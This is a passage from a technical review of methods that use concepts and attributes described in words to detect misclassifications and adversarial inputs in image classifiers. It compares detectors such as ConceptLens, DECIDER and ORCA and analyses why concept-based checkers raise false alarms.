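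Different decision rules may explain why Nanda and colleagues report high detection rates, even though a checker should agree with the network if the attributes it uses follow the false label. Gulshad and colleagues choose the nearest class, so attributes that have moved just over halfway towards the false class already give the false label. Nanda and colleagues require a complete match on CIFAR-10, so the same partial movement would raise a flag.

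The measurements fit this explanation for the animals and the mixed classes, where an attack moved the attributes by less than the distance between the two classes' lists. For the birds, the two distances overlapped. Bird species share many attributes, so a small movement can cover the whole distance, and even a strict check would have more trouble with them.

The attribute model was nevertheless about 30 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary classifier when attacks made small alterations to the bird images. This is weak evidence of robustness, because Gulshad and colleagues did not attack the attribute model directly.

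Gulshad and colleagues also used a separate object detector to search the image for the predicted attributes and draw boxes around them. In their examples, the detector found attributes shared by the true and false classes, but not those belonging only to the false class, such as a "spotted wing" on a bird without spots. This comes closer to the original promise of checking an answer against visible evidence. But the examples are few, the detector also missed some attributes in clean images, and they report no detection or false-alarm rates.

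### Uncertain concepts as a warning

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how uncertain the concept scores are instead of comparing the concepts with the predicted class. It builds on sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a layer's activity with a small number of active features. Some of these features are trained to represent named concepts, such as "beard". A vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, labels whether each concept is present, and another model marks where it is.

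Each concept score lies between 0 and 1 and serves as a probability. Its entropy is highest when the score is near one half, so high entropy means that it is unclear whether the network's features contain the concept. Ding and colleagues flag images whose entropy exceeds a threshold.

In one layer of a network that classified faces as male or female, average entropy was 0.222 for correct predictions, 0.246 for ordinary errors and 0.379 for images attacked with FGSM. The average for errors was much closer to that for correct predictions than the average for attacked images was, and Ding and colleagues do not report how well entropy detects errors.

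On ImageNet the pattern was less regular. In the earliest layer tested in one network, attacked images had lower entropy than clean ones (0.171 versus 0.225). An operator would have to know which layer to use and whether an attack raises or lowers entropy there.

The detector's AUROC on FGSM attacks ranged from 0.869 to 0.974 across two networks and two datasets. The best of six other detectors scored between 0.828 and 0.901, and feature squeezing scored between 0.475 and 0.622. The 0.869 result, for one of the ImageNet networks, is surprising because average entropy in the layer that produced it was almost the same for attacked images (0.186) as for clean ones (0.185).

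FGSM was the only attack in this comparison, and a detector can catch it from the image alone, so these results are weak evidence that the concepts help detect attacks.

### Does the picture fit the label?

A concept check can also use a model that shares nothing with the network. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents ConceptLens, which uses ALBEF, a vision-language model trained on 14.1 million captioned images. ConceptLens gives ALBEF the image and the sentence "this is an image of", completed with the network's label. It then measures how similar the image and sentence are, how likely ALBEF is to predict the label when it is hidden, and which parts of the image ALBEF attends to for that label.

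A simple statistical model learns the usual range of these measurements from clean images and flags images that fall too far outside it, so the detector needs no examples of attacks. Chang and colleagues tested it on 500 successful attacks of each kind on a CIFAR-10 network. They also tried BLIP, another vision-language model, in place of ALBEF. They mainly compared their detector with DNN-GP, which needs the full training set to train its own image encoder.

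| Attack | ConceptLens with ALBEF | ConceptLens with BLIP | DNN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 93% | 99.5% | 100% |
| JSMA | 96.5% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Three pixels changed | 90% | 100% | 92.5% |
| C&W | 66% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 52.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5–1.5% | 1–1.5% | 1–4% |

Older detectors were less consistent. MagNet, which reconstructs the image and measures the error, caught only 7% of the FGSM attacks in the table. NIC, which checks for unusual activity inside the network, caught 95% of C&W attacks with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

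Naming concepts did little to improve detection. When Chang and colleagues extended the sentence for airplanes to mention wings, body and sky, detection of DeepFool rose from 76% to 81.5%, but detection of three-pixel attacks fell from 97.5% to 89%. The class name alone worked best overall, and changing the vision-language model affected detection far more than adding concepts did. ConceptLens is therefore better described as an independent second model that tests whether the picture fits the label than as a check on the network's reasons.

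Even that description may be too generous for the ALBEF version. A small alteration preserves more of the original image than a large one, so the false label should be at least as easy to recognize as wrong. Yet this version missed many C&W and DeepFool examples, which alter the image least, and caught nearly all the examples from attacks that alter it more. It may have been responding partly to the noise itself. The BLIP version does not have this weakness.

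Chang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They argue that one would require a lot of resources or be unlikely to work, partly because the developer would keep the detector private. They concede that an attacker with full access could in theory build a copy of the detector and optimise against it.

They also did not test the detector on the network's ordinary mistakes, a test that would show whether it responds to adversarial noise or to a mismatch between picture and label. A misclassified but unaltered photograph contains no adversarial noise, so the detector could catch it only by the mismatch.

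## Can attributes described in words expose ordinary misclassifications?

Many misclassifications involve no attacker and arise from the network's training data. If most waterbirds in the training photographs swim on a lake, the network may learn to recognise the lake. This spurious correlation fails for a duck on a lawn. If the training set has many more dogs than cats, the network may label doubtful cats as dogs. Under distribution shift, for example from photographs to sketches, the features the network learned may be missing. Confidence scores can miss such errors because a network that relies on the background may still be very confident.

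In *DECIDER*, Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues (2024) check for these failures using attributes, which are concepts that a language model describes in words. They hope that a checker based on phrases about feet and beaks will depend less on the lake.

### How DECIDER works

DECIDER uses CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors in a shared space. The vector of an image points in nearly the same direction as the vector of a phrase that fits it. The system works in four steps:

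1. GPT-3, a language model, lists short phrases that describe how each class looks. For birds, the prompt asks for 100 two-word phrases about features such as feet, beak and plumage.
2. CLIP turns each phrase into a vector.
3. The checker learns to turn images into vectors in the same space. It measures the similarity between an image's vector and every phrase, then takes the mean or the maximum for each class as that class's score. Training on labelled images raises the score of the correct class.
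4. The system compares the checker's class probabilities with the network's and flags the image if they differ enough.

Training gives more weight to images that the checker gets wrong. The weight is 2 if the network got the image right, which should reduce false alarms, and 1.5 if the network was also wrong, which should reduce the errors they share.

The checker has almost the same design as the network and takes the output of one of the network's early layers as its input, so the two are not fully separate. However, they share fewer layers than in the design of Nanda and colleagues.

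### A two-class example

The disagreement score is a cross-entropy,

s(x) = −Σ p_c log q_c,

where p_c is the network's probability for class c and q_c is the checker's. A high score marks a likely failure. The paper's notation is confusing here, because its general rule flags low scores. To fit that rule, the cross-entropy needs a minus sign, which Subramanyam and colleagues do mention for two of the scores they compare it with.

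Suppose the classes are waterbird and landbird:

| Network (waterbird, landbird) | Checker (waterbird, landbird) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.47 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.67 |

When the network confidently predicts "waterbird" but the checker favours "landbird", the score is −0.9 log 0.2 − 0.1 log 0.8 = 1.47, about four times the score when they agree.

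In the last row the two models agree exactly, but the score is higher than in the first row. Cross-entropy is the sum of the network's uncertainty (its entropy) and a measure of how far the checker's probabilities differ from the network's. DECIDER's score is therefore partly a confidence score, and the checker is useful only if the sum detects misclassifications better than entropy alone.

Subramanyam and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of accepted predictions matches the network's accuracy on validation images. If the network is right on 75% of those images, the system flags about a quarter of them. They use the same rule for the competing scores.

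### Results by type of failure

The paper reports failure recall (the detection rate) and success recall, the share of correct predictions that are not flagged (one minus the false-alarm rate). It combines them in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between being flagged and being wrong. The MCC is 1 for perfect flagging and 0 for random flagging. When the share of flagged inputs equals the network's error rate, the MCC equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

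The table compares the better version of DECIDER (mean or maximum) with the best of three confidence scores: the highest softmax probability, entropy, and energy, which is computed from the network's raw outputs.

| Cause of failure | Images | Detection rate, DECIDER / confidence | False-alarm rate, DECIDER / confidence | MCC, DECIDER / confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches label in training | Waterbirds | 61% / 49% | 14% / 20% | 0.46 / 0.28 |
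| Hair colour linked to gender | CelebA | 54% / 43% | 3% / 4% | 0.49 / 0.37 |
| Three times as many dogs as cats | Cats vs Dogs | 58% / 43% | 4% / 8% | 0.55 / 0.34 |
| None added | CIFAR-100 | 79% / 69% | 25% / 19% | 0.53 / 0.51 |
| Noise, blur and other corruptions | CIFAR100-C | 84% / 78% | 45% / 38% | 0.40 / 0.38 |

On the three biased datasets, DECIDER caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms. On CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version, it caught more errors mainly by flagging more images, and the MCC hardly rose.

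The choice between mean and maximum matters too. On CelebA, the maximum version scored 0.374, barely above the best confidence score at 0.368.

On Waterbirds, the checker was right on 82% of images and the network on 75%. An operator could therefore cut the error rate from 25% to 18% by using the checker's labels, without anyone reviewing flags. In the other cases where the paper reports both accuracies, they differ by about three percentage points or less.

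To test performance under distribution shift, Subramanyam and colleagues used PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. They trained on one style at a time and tested on all four. The better version of DECIDER beat every confidence score in all 16 combinations, but its results varied widely. After training on cartoons, it reached an MCC of 0.62 on sketches, compared with 0.29 for the best confidence score. After training on photographs, its MCC on cartoons was only 0.14.

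When the training images were sketches and the test images were photographs, the maximum version caught 98.5% of the errors but also flagged 88.5% of the correct predictions. The threshold was set on sketches, and most photographs scored above it. Such flags indicate that the whole batch is unfamiliar but hardly help to find the wrong predictions in it.

The paper reports only detection rates, not false-alarm rates, for DomainNet (345 classes in several styles) and ImageNet-Sketch (sketches of 1,000 classes). After training on photographs, DECIDER caught 77% to 85% of errors on four other DomainNet styles, compared with 68% to 71% for the best confidence score. On ImageNet-Sketch, DECIDER caught 95% and the best confidence score caught 90%. But the network misclassified 67% to 89% of all these images, and without false-alarm rates, the higher detection rates are weak evidence that DECIDER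 works better on them.

### What do the attributes contribute?

Subramanyam and colleagues tested poor attribute lists on Waterbirds. Adding five attributes of the other class to each list lowered the MCC from 0.46 to 0.34, and removing five attributes from each lowered it to 0.33. Both are still above the 0.28 for entropy.

These drops are large if the lists contained the 100 phrases requested in the prompt. One irrelevant phrase can cause errors in the maximum version, because a single strong match decides a class's score. It is less clear why losing five of 100 phrases would do as much damage. Some of the drop may be chance variation between training runs, which the paper does not report.

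In the mean version, the individual attributes do not matter at all. The average similarity between an image's vector z and K phrases is

(1/K) Σ cos(z, e_k) = ẑ · ē,

where ẑ is z scaled to length 1 and ē is the average of the phrase vectors, each scaled the same way. The checker thus compares the image with one fixed vector per class, as an ordinary classifier does in its last layer. Its score for "waterbird" does not depend on whether it detected feet, a beak or neither, as long as the total is the same.

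The training also doesn't teach the checker to find feet in particular. As with the class-wide labels of Nanda and colleagues, the checker could meet the training objective by recognising something else, such as the lake. The Waterbirds result suggests that the checker relied on the lake less than the network did, but the attributes may not be the reason.

Data augmentation is another possible explanation. The checker trains on images that AugMix has distorted or CutMix has combined with part of another image. Without this augmentation, its MCC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.53 to 0.27, well below the 0.51 for entropy. The paper mentions augmentation only for the checker and doesn't test a checker with augmentation but without attributes, which would separate the two effects.

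The starting layer also affects performance. On Waterbirds, with a vision transformer, the maximum version reached an MCC of 0.42 when it started from the first layer and 0.30 when it started from the ninth. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that early layers carry less of the network's bias.

DECIDER also uses the attributes to explain why it flagged an input. It changes their weights until the checker's probabilities match the network's, and treats the attributes it had to weaken as ones the network neglected. For a cat labelled "dog", these included "thin whiskers". The changed weights make the checker repeat the mistake, which is only indirect evidence of how the network made it.

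### Would another network or CLIP do as well?

Subramanyam and colleagues also trained five ordinary networks from different random starting points and scored each image by the share of pairs that disagreed. DECIDER did better on Waterbirds, CelebA and Cats vs Dogs. This is plausible, because networks trained on the same biased photographs probably learn the same shortcut. The comparison is somewhat unequal, though, because five networks choosing between two classes can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so their score has only three possible values, while DECIDER's varies continuously.

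They then used CLIP itself as the checker, apparently on Waterbirds. The MCC was −0.01 when CLIP compared images with class names and 0.02 when it used the attributes, so CLIP's disagreement with the network was not evidence that the network was wrong. They attribute this to CLIP's visual features, which can differ greatly from the network's.

This explanation is incomplete, because a checker normally detects errors better when its own errors differ from the network's. With two classes, exactly one model is wrong whenever the two disagree. If CLIP beat chance and its disagreements were still uninformative, it must have been wrong on more than half of the network's errors, perhaps because it also relied on backgrounds. CLIP may instead have been close to guessing, or its probabilities may have been too even for a disagreement to show in the cross-entropy. The paper does not report CLIP's accuracy,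 which would help to decide between these possibilities.

CLIP can be a good checker on other images. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) used RIVAL10, a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes. The network it tested was right on 96.7% of 5,000 test images, and CLIP on 98.8%. CLIP gave the correct label for 145 of the network's 163 errors, so flagging every image on which the two disagreed would have caught at least 89% of the errors, with about 40 false alarms.

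Hu and colleagues consider CLIP too slow to run on every input, so their check uses a linear map to translate the network's internal features into CLIP's space. For each pair of 18 attributes, it records which one fits the image better, for example "metallic" rather than "ears". It flags the image if the resulting pattern is closer to the pattern for past errors than to the one for past correct predictions.

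Overall, this check caught 16.3% of ordinary errors and flagged 4.9% of correct predictions. But the detection rates for the ten classes range from 50% to 100%, so an overall rate that combined them would have to be at least 50%. The 16.3% may come from a different calculation. The test included only about 40 errors, so neither the overall detection rate nor the class rates are reliable.

### ORCA: counting the attributes of the predicted class

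ORCA has no separate network to check. It classifies images with CLIP and measures confidence by how well the best-matching attributes agree on a class. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, give each class K attributes and rank all the attributes of all classes by their similarity to the image. The class with the most attributes in the top K becomes the label, and

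confidence = (attributes of the predicted class in the top K) / K.

Suppose K is 5. If four of the top five attributes belong to "ship" and one to "airplane", ORCA outputs "ship" with a confidence of 0.8. If two belong to "automobile" and the rest to three other classes, it outputs "automobile" with a confidence of 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag the image.

A second version, ORCA-R, gives higher-ranked attributes more weight. When K is 5, the weights are proportional to the logarithms of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The two automobile attributes then give a confidence of 0.52 if they rank first and second, but 0.38 if they rank third and fourth.

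In one of the paper's examples, CLIP labels a ship "automobile" because there is a road in the picture. The top attributes include "road vehicle" and "four wheels" for automobiles but also "cargo area" and "trailer" for trucks. Because these two wrong classes compete, ORCA's confidence is low, which exposes the error. If the road had produced only automobile attributes, ORCA would have given the wrong label with high confidence.

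The table gives the AUROC in percent for two versions of CLIP. "Plain" is the highest softmax probability when CLIP compares an image with the class names. "Averaged" is the same score when CLIP averages the image's similarities to each class's attributes.

| Images | ResNet-101: plain | Averaged | ORCA-R | ViT-B/32: plain | Averaged | ORCA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.98 | 85.84 | 85.93 | 88.92 | 89.28 | 89.00 |
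| CIFAR-100 | 80.72 | 80.22 | 80.46 | 81.15 | 82.54 | 83.40 |
| ImageNet | 78.93 | 80.09 | 80.57 | 79.44 | 80.77 | 80.91 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 61.73 | 64.89 | 69.01 | 76.42 | 73.93 | 77.55 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 68.13 | 73.44 | 74.28 | 77.92 | 77.47 | 78.24 |

With ResNet-101, ORCA-R brought no gain on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On ImageNet with ViT-B/32, it gained about 1.5 points over plain confidence, but averaging the same attributes gained 1.3, so the ranking itself added only about 0.2. It helped more on satellite images, which are unlike most of CLIP's training data.

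These scores also cover different sets of errors, because ORCA changes the labels as well as the confidence. Its accuracy on ImageNet with ViT-B/32 was 63.2%, compared with 58.4% for plain CLIP.

ORCA-R's gain on ImageNet is about as large as the difference between two papers' measurements of plain confidence. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) reports 80.8% for plain confidence with the same version of CLIP, almost equal to ORCA-R's 80.9%. The ViLU detector, which learns from examples of CLIP's errors, reached 89.5%.

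ORCA's advantage is clearer at a strict threshold. If the system may flag only 5% of correct predictions, plain confidence with ViT-B/32 catches 27% of errors on ImageNet, and unweighted ORCA catches 31%. On EuroSAT, ORCA-R raises the detection rate from 20% to 29%. ORCA would still miss about seven in ten errors on both datasets.

### Correcting the network on classes it confuses

Attributes can also help repair a network before anyone uses it. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) look for classes that a network often mistakes for one another. They then train a simple concept model, which uses attributes from a language model, to imitate the network's outputs for those classes. Imitation would make a checker share the network's errors, but here it lets the researchers look for the attributes behind those errors.

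The method adds up how much each attribute lowers the correct class's score or raises a wrong class's score, and sets the weights of the most harmful attributes to zero. It then trains the original network to match the edited concept model on the confused classes and the network's own earlier outputs on the other classes.

In one example, a network had labelled a sword lily "bougainvillea". The edit removed an attribute describing a prominent spike in the centre of the flower, which the network had apparently detected in both species. After retraining, the network labelled the flower correctly.

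Accuracy rose for every network and dataset tested, but usually by about one percentage point. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, from 80.9% to 83.6%. Xiong and colleagues also removed attributes at random, which gave smaller gains. For one network on a set of flower photographs, accuracy was 94.3% before the repair, 94.7% after random removal and 95.4% after removing the chosen attributes. In five of six such comparisons, random removal produced 38% to 75% of the gain from removing the chosen attributes, so much of the improvement probably comes from the retraining.

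The repair's gains were fairly stable when it edited less than a quarter of the classes, but fell sharply when it edited all of them, because the simple concept model then imitated the network poorly. The method also does not flag likely misclassifications, so it does not help with the errors it fails to correct.

### Learned concepts, failure histories and language models

Systems from 2026 rely less on lists of attributes for each class. *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find concepts inside CLIP and trains a small network to predict failures from the 300 most active ones. On a mixture of ordinary, corrupted and attacked images, its AUROC was 93.9% for CIFAR-10, 85.6% for CIFAR-100 and 81.4% for ImageNet. ORCA-R scored 85.3%, 77.3% and 60.5% on the same images.

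FailSAE has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled examples of all these kinds of failure, while ORCA needs no training. But ORCA's score of 60.5% is not far above chance, which suggests that its modest results on clean ImageNet photographs do not carry over to altered ones.

FailSAE also supports the idea behind ORCA. Among the 1,000 concepts most often active, 703 were specific to a class when CLIP was right and only 586 when it made an ordinary error. The rest were ambiguous or related to style. However, many of the learned concepts are hard to put into words. The researchers inspected the most strongly active 5% and found a consistent class-related meaning in only about a quarter.

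*CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) instead measures how often the network has failed on images with each attribute. If 200 training images match "snow" and the network got 30 of them wrong, "snow" has a failure ratio of 0.15. A regression combines the ratios of an image's ten best-matching attributes with the network's confidence and the labels of similar training images. This could catch an error that DECIDER and ORCA would miss, in which every visible attribute fits the wrong label but the network has often failed on images with that combination.

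CAFD selects images for people to label, and it is tested on how many distinct faults, or groups of similar errors, those images reveal. Among the 100 CIFAR-10 images it ranked highest, it found 75 distinct faults, compared with 68 for the best competing method and 61 for the best simple confidence score. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found that the failure ratios were among the most influential inputs to the regression, but they give no results for a version without these ratios.

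All these tests used images, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues leave other kinds of data to future work. The closest result for text comes from *Legible Failures* (2026), which studies the errors language models make when tracking which items in a prompt belong together. A probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, predicts the answer, and a score measures how strongly the probe and the model disagree. Across eight models, this score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 81% to 95%. The result supports checking a model against its internal state, but the probe doesn't use attributes described in words, so the result doesn't show whether they would help.

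## Why would the checker disagree when the network is right?

False alarms have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. The table lists four causes, the mistakes each produces, and a test that can reveal each cause.

| Cause | False alarms | Missed errors | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation leaves out details | if the checker outputs a label | if it compares concept profiles | train a classifier on the true concepts |
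| The map is unstable | yes | sometimes | rerun the explanation on near-identical copies |
| Concept detectors respond to something else | yes | yes | measure concept accuracy on labelled images; retrain with another seed |
| A harmless change upsets the checker | yes | if both models make the same mistake | change labelled images slightly and count the flips |

### Details the explanation leaves out

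A mask or a list of concepts contains less information than the image. The checker that saw only masks labelled 60% of them correctly. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy for concept bottleneck models on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them parts of objects. An ordinary network labelled 77% of the images correctly. Three "hard" concept models, which pass on only a yes or no for each concept, got 9% or 10% right, although 98% of their concept predictions were correct. Better concept detectors would hardly help, since a classifier given the true concepts reached only about 12%.

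If one of these models checked that network, it would raise a false alarm on at least 67% of all images, because the network is right on 77% and the checker on at most 10%. Its precision could not exceed 26%.

The loss was milder in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025), which kept a random quarter of the 112 concepts in CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The accuracy of a plain concept model fell from 71% to 56%, while an ordinary network stayed at 71%. That gap alone would cause false alarms on at least 15% of the images.

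A checker that only compares the detected concepts with the predicted class's profile can instead agree when the network is wrong. Two dog breeds may both have a head, a body, legs and a tail. If the network confuses them, every detected part fits the wrong breed, so the checker misses the error.

The designer can reveal the gap before building any detectors by training a classifier on the true concepts. Retraining the checker from a different random starting point does not reveal it, since every version lacks the same details.

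### Maps that change while the label stays the same

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, searched for small changes to ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images that would alter the attribution map but not the label. They obtained very different maps with every method they tried. They chose the changes deliberately, so their result is evidence that maps can change while the label stays the same, but it doesn't measure how often this happens by accident.

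Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that the usual stability tests often treat a change in the network's response as a fault in the explanation map. These tests compare the maps of two images that look alike, but the network may respond to the images quite differently, in which case a faithful map should change too. In one of their examples, the network mislabelled about half of the copies of an image when random noise of up to 0.05 was added to each pixel value, and 85% when the noise was up to 0.06.

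They therefore count a copy x̃ as similar to x only if the network treats it similarly too:

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖₂ ≤ ρ

Here F_y is the network's raw output for the predicted class y, δ limits the difference in output, and ρ limits the difference in pixels. The instability of a map g is its average change, ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖₂, over copies x̃ within these limits. Kiourti and colleagues train a small image generator for each image to produce the copies.

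They compared well-trained networks with networks that had seen the training data only once or twice. Under an older stability measure, integrated gradients ranked last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the poorly trained one. Under the new measure, the methods ranked in the same order on both networks. This supports their argument, although their limit on the output, δ = 5, is loose. If the other outputs stay fixed, a fall of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 150, so the network may still be much less sure about some of the "similar" copies.

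An operator can test a single flag the same way by making slightly altered copies of the image, keeping those for which the network's outputs barely change, and recomputing the map for each. If the checker flags some copies and passes others, the flag is weak evidence about the network. Versions of SHAP that rely on random sampling can give different maps for the same unaltered image, so running them twice is a quick first test.

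A more stable map is not necessarily better. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the input, was the second most stable method in the comparison but had the lowest fidelity, meaning that its scores corresponded least to how the output changed when pixels were removed. Smoothing might therefore reduce false alarms but also hide some real errors.

The checker's decision can also depend on the method used to draw the map. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of a concept's map falls on the correct part of a bird. For one model, the share was 40% with Grad-CAM, 68% with Guided Grad-CAM and 29% with a third method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient. Another model ranked last of six under Grad-CAM and tied for first under the third method. A checker that expects the map to cover the beak could thus accept a prediction with one method and reject the same prediction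 with another.

### Concept scores that carry the label

A concept detector leaks when its score contains information about the class that the named concept does not. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) writes the condition as

I(ĉᵢ; Y) > I(cᵢ; Y),

where ĉᵢ is the predicted score for concept i, cᵢ its true value and Y the class. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a model learns to score "long beak" at 0.81 for herons and 0.93 for storks. Both scores mean yes, but the next layer can tell the species from the decimals.

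Leakage explains how "soft" concept models, which pass on scores instead of a yes or no, reached 71% to 75% on PartImageNet when the true concepts support only about 12%. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in the hard models. A designer with a short list of concepts must therefore choose between a hard checker that raises many false alarms and a soft one that recognises classes using information it does not show.

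Some models also use information that their concept scores leave out. Concept embedding models (CEMs) represent each concept with a vector but show the user only a single score. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained a CEM that identified 67.5% of birds correctly. A simple classifier that received only the displayed scores identified 52.2%. When such a checker disagrees with the network, the reason may not appear in the explanation.

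*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a direct test for leakage, which involves retraining the model with the concept labels shuffled among the images and checking whether it can still classify. In that paper's leakage tests, a model built without concept labels leaked strongly. However, a low leakage score does not prove that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the model with the lowest score, close to zero, predicted the class from the image without using its concepts.

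### Detectors that recognise the species

A detector may give the right answer for the wrong reason, whether or not it is leaky. Most concept models for CUB train on class-level labels, which, like the class-wide labels of Nanda and colleagues, let a model succeed by recognising the species and outputting the attributes assigned to it.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38,400 generated images of birds, each with one attribute changed from the real species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People recognised the changed attribute 94.0% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the best concept model, even though some of the models tested had been about 97% accurate on CUB's own concepts.

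Bader and colleagues stress that 45.7% is below the 50% of a coin toss, which is a slightly unfair baseline for a detector that rarely gives a positive result. The results from a standard model that learned concepts and species together are more informative. It detected the new attribute in 34% of images and the attribute that was no longer there in 46%.

In a checker, this causes missed errors. If the network labels an unfamiliar bird "blue jay" and the detectors also misidentify it as a blue jay, they report a blue crown and the prediction passes. It also causes false alarms when the network is right but the detectors misidentify the bird as a similar species. The operator then sees several concepts that contradict the network's label, which look like independent evidence but may all come from one misidentification.

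Saralajew and colleagues found a similar shortcut by blurring parts of real photographs. When they blurred the part that a concept describes, the CEM's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the model's predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. They also built a model that computes each score from one small patch of the image. When trained on class-level labels, it often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. It did this less when trained on labels made for each photograph.

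A test of concept accuracy therefore needs labels for individual images. The CEM's concept accuracy was 95% when Saralajew and colleagues trained and tested it on class-level labels, and 80% when they used per-image labels. Some of that drop comes from annotators' mistakes, since only one person labelled each photograph.

### What another seed can reveal

*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* tests detectors by swapping them between models. Each model has a detector, which finds concepts, and a head, which uses them to predict a class. If "grey leg" stands for the same feature in two detectors trained from different seeds, either detector should work with the other's head.

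On images of coloured shapes, the result depended on how strongly training rewarded correct concepts:

| Weight on correct concepts | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy after swapping | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At the lowest weight, the models classified almost perfectly, but their predicted concepts were barely more accurate than guesses. Each model had apparently learned an encoding that only its own head could use.

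On CUB, with full weight on the concepts, swapping detectors reduced performance by less than one percentage point. This doesn't contradict Bader and colleagues, because detectors would also be interchangeable if every seed learned the same shortcut of inferring attributes from the species. Finding a mistake that all runs make requires labelled images, since retraining only reveals errors specific to one run.

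Disagreement between seeds is still informative about individual images. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, five detectors gave "grey leg" scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the head labelled the bird a shiny cowbird, another dark species. Across the test set, uncertainty between seeds had a correlation of −0.46 with correctness. An operator should trust a checker less on images where seeds disagree, but these may also be the images on which the network fails.

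### Leakage under distribution shift

Leaked information can also reduce accuracy when the images change. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added black and white specks to the CUB photographs. At a noise level of 5%, a CEM with a quarter of the concepts had an accuracy of 24%, compared with 74% on clean images.

They then corrected the concepts by hand, as an expert might. Even with every concept set to its true value, the CEM remained much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, whereas a plain concept model became equally accurate on both. Correcting the plain model replaces a wrong score with a fixed value, but the CEM's corrected vectors still contain information from the noisy image that is unlike anything in the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning.

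A poisoned checker can display correct concepts and still output the wrong class. This causes a false alarm if the network classifies the noisy image correctly, and can hide an error if it doesn't. If the checker's label stays wrong after the concepts of a flagged image are corrected, that suggests leaked information or missing concepts. Concept scores also become less certain on shifted images, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose reducing the leaked part of a concept as its score approaches one half.

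### Small changes to the picture

Two classifiers that agree on one image may disagree on a slightly different one. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) started with generated images that an ordinary network and a concept model labeled the same way. They altered these images in two ways. A geometric change adds a little noise to the generator's internal code for the image, and a semantic change switches some of the image's concepts on or off.

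| Change | CUB: network | CUB: concept model | RIVAL10: network | RIVAL10: concept model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest geometric | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Largest geometric | 92.6% | 93.2% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| One concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% | 6.2% | 6.1% |

The percentages are the shares of labels that changed. On CUB, the concept model's labels changed slightly more often in every setting, but only the difference for five switched concepts was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons.

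Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the two models came to disagree, but their figures give a range. After the smallest geometric change on CUB, the share of images must lie between 4.3%, if the network's label changed only when the concept model's did, and 58.5%, if the two labels never changed together. Even 4.3% would be a nuisance in a system whose network is usually right.

However, some of these changes are not harmless. Noise in a generator's code can turn one species into another, in which case the changed label may be correct. Similar classes make this more likely. When Zhang and colleagues added five similar classes to RIVAL10's ten, a medium-sized geometric change altered about 10% of the network's labels, compared with less than 1% after they added five dissimilar ones.

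The number of changed concepts was a poor predictor of label changes. The largest geometric change on RIVAL10 switched an average of 8.4 of the generator's 18 concepts but changed almost no labels. If a checker's detectors pick up those switches, a rule that requires all 18 concepts to match would probably flag most of these images. A checker that outputs a class would flag hardly any.

### Sorting a batch of flags

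Suppose a system for identifying birds has flagged 200 photographs. Three people who know birds label each one without seeing either model's answer. They agree on 150 and split on the other 50, which go into an ambiguous group. Of the 150 clear photographs, the network was wrong on 40 and right on 110.

The operator then looks for the cause of the 110 false alarms, one test at a time:

| Test | Result | Flags | Likely cause |
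|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the explanation on near-identical copies | the flag usually disappears | 25 | unstable explanation |
| Retrain the checker with four other seeds | most versions raise no flag | 30 | accident of training |
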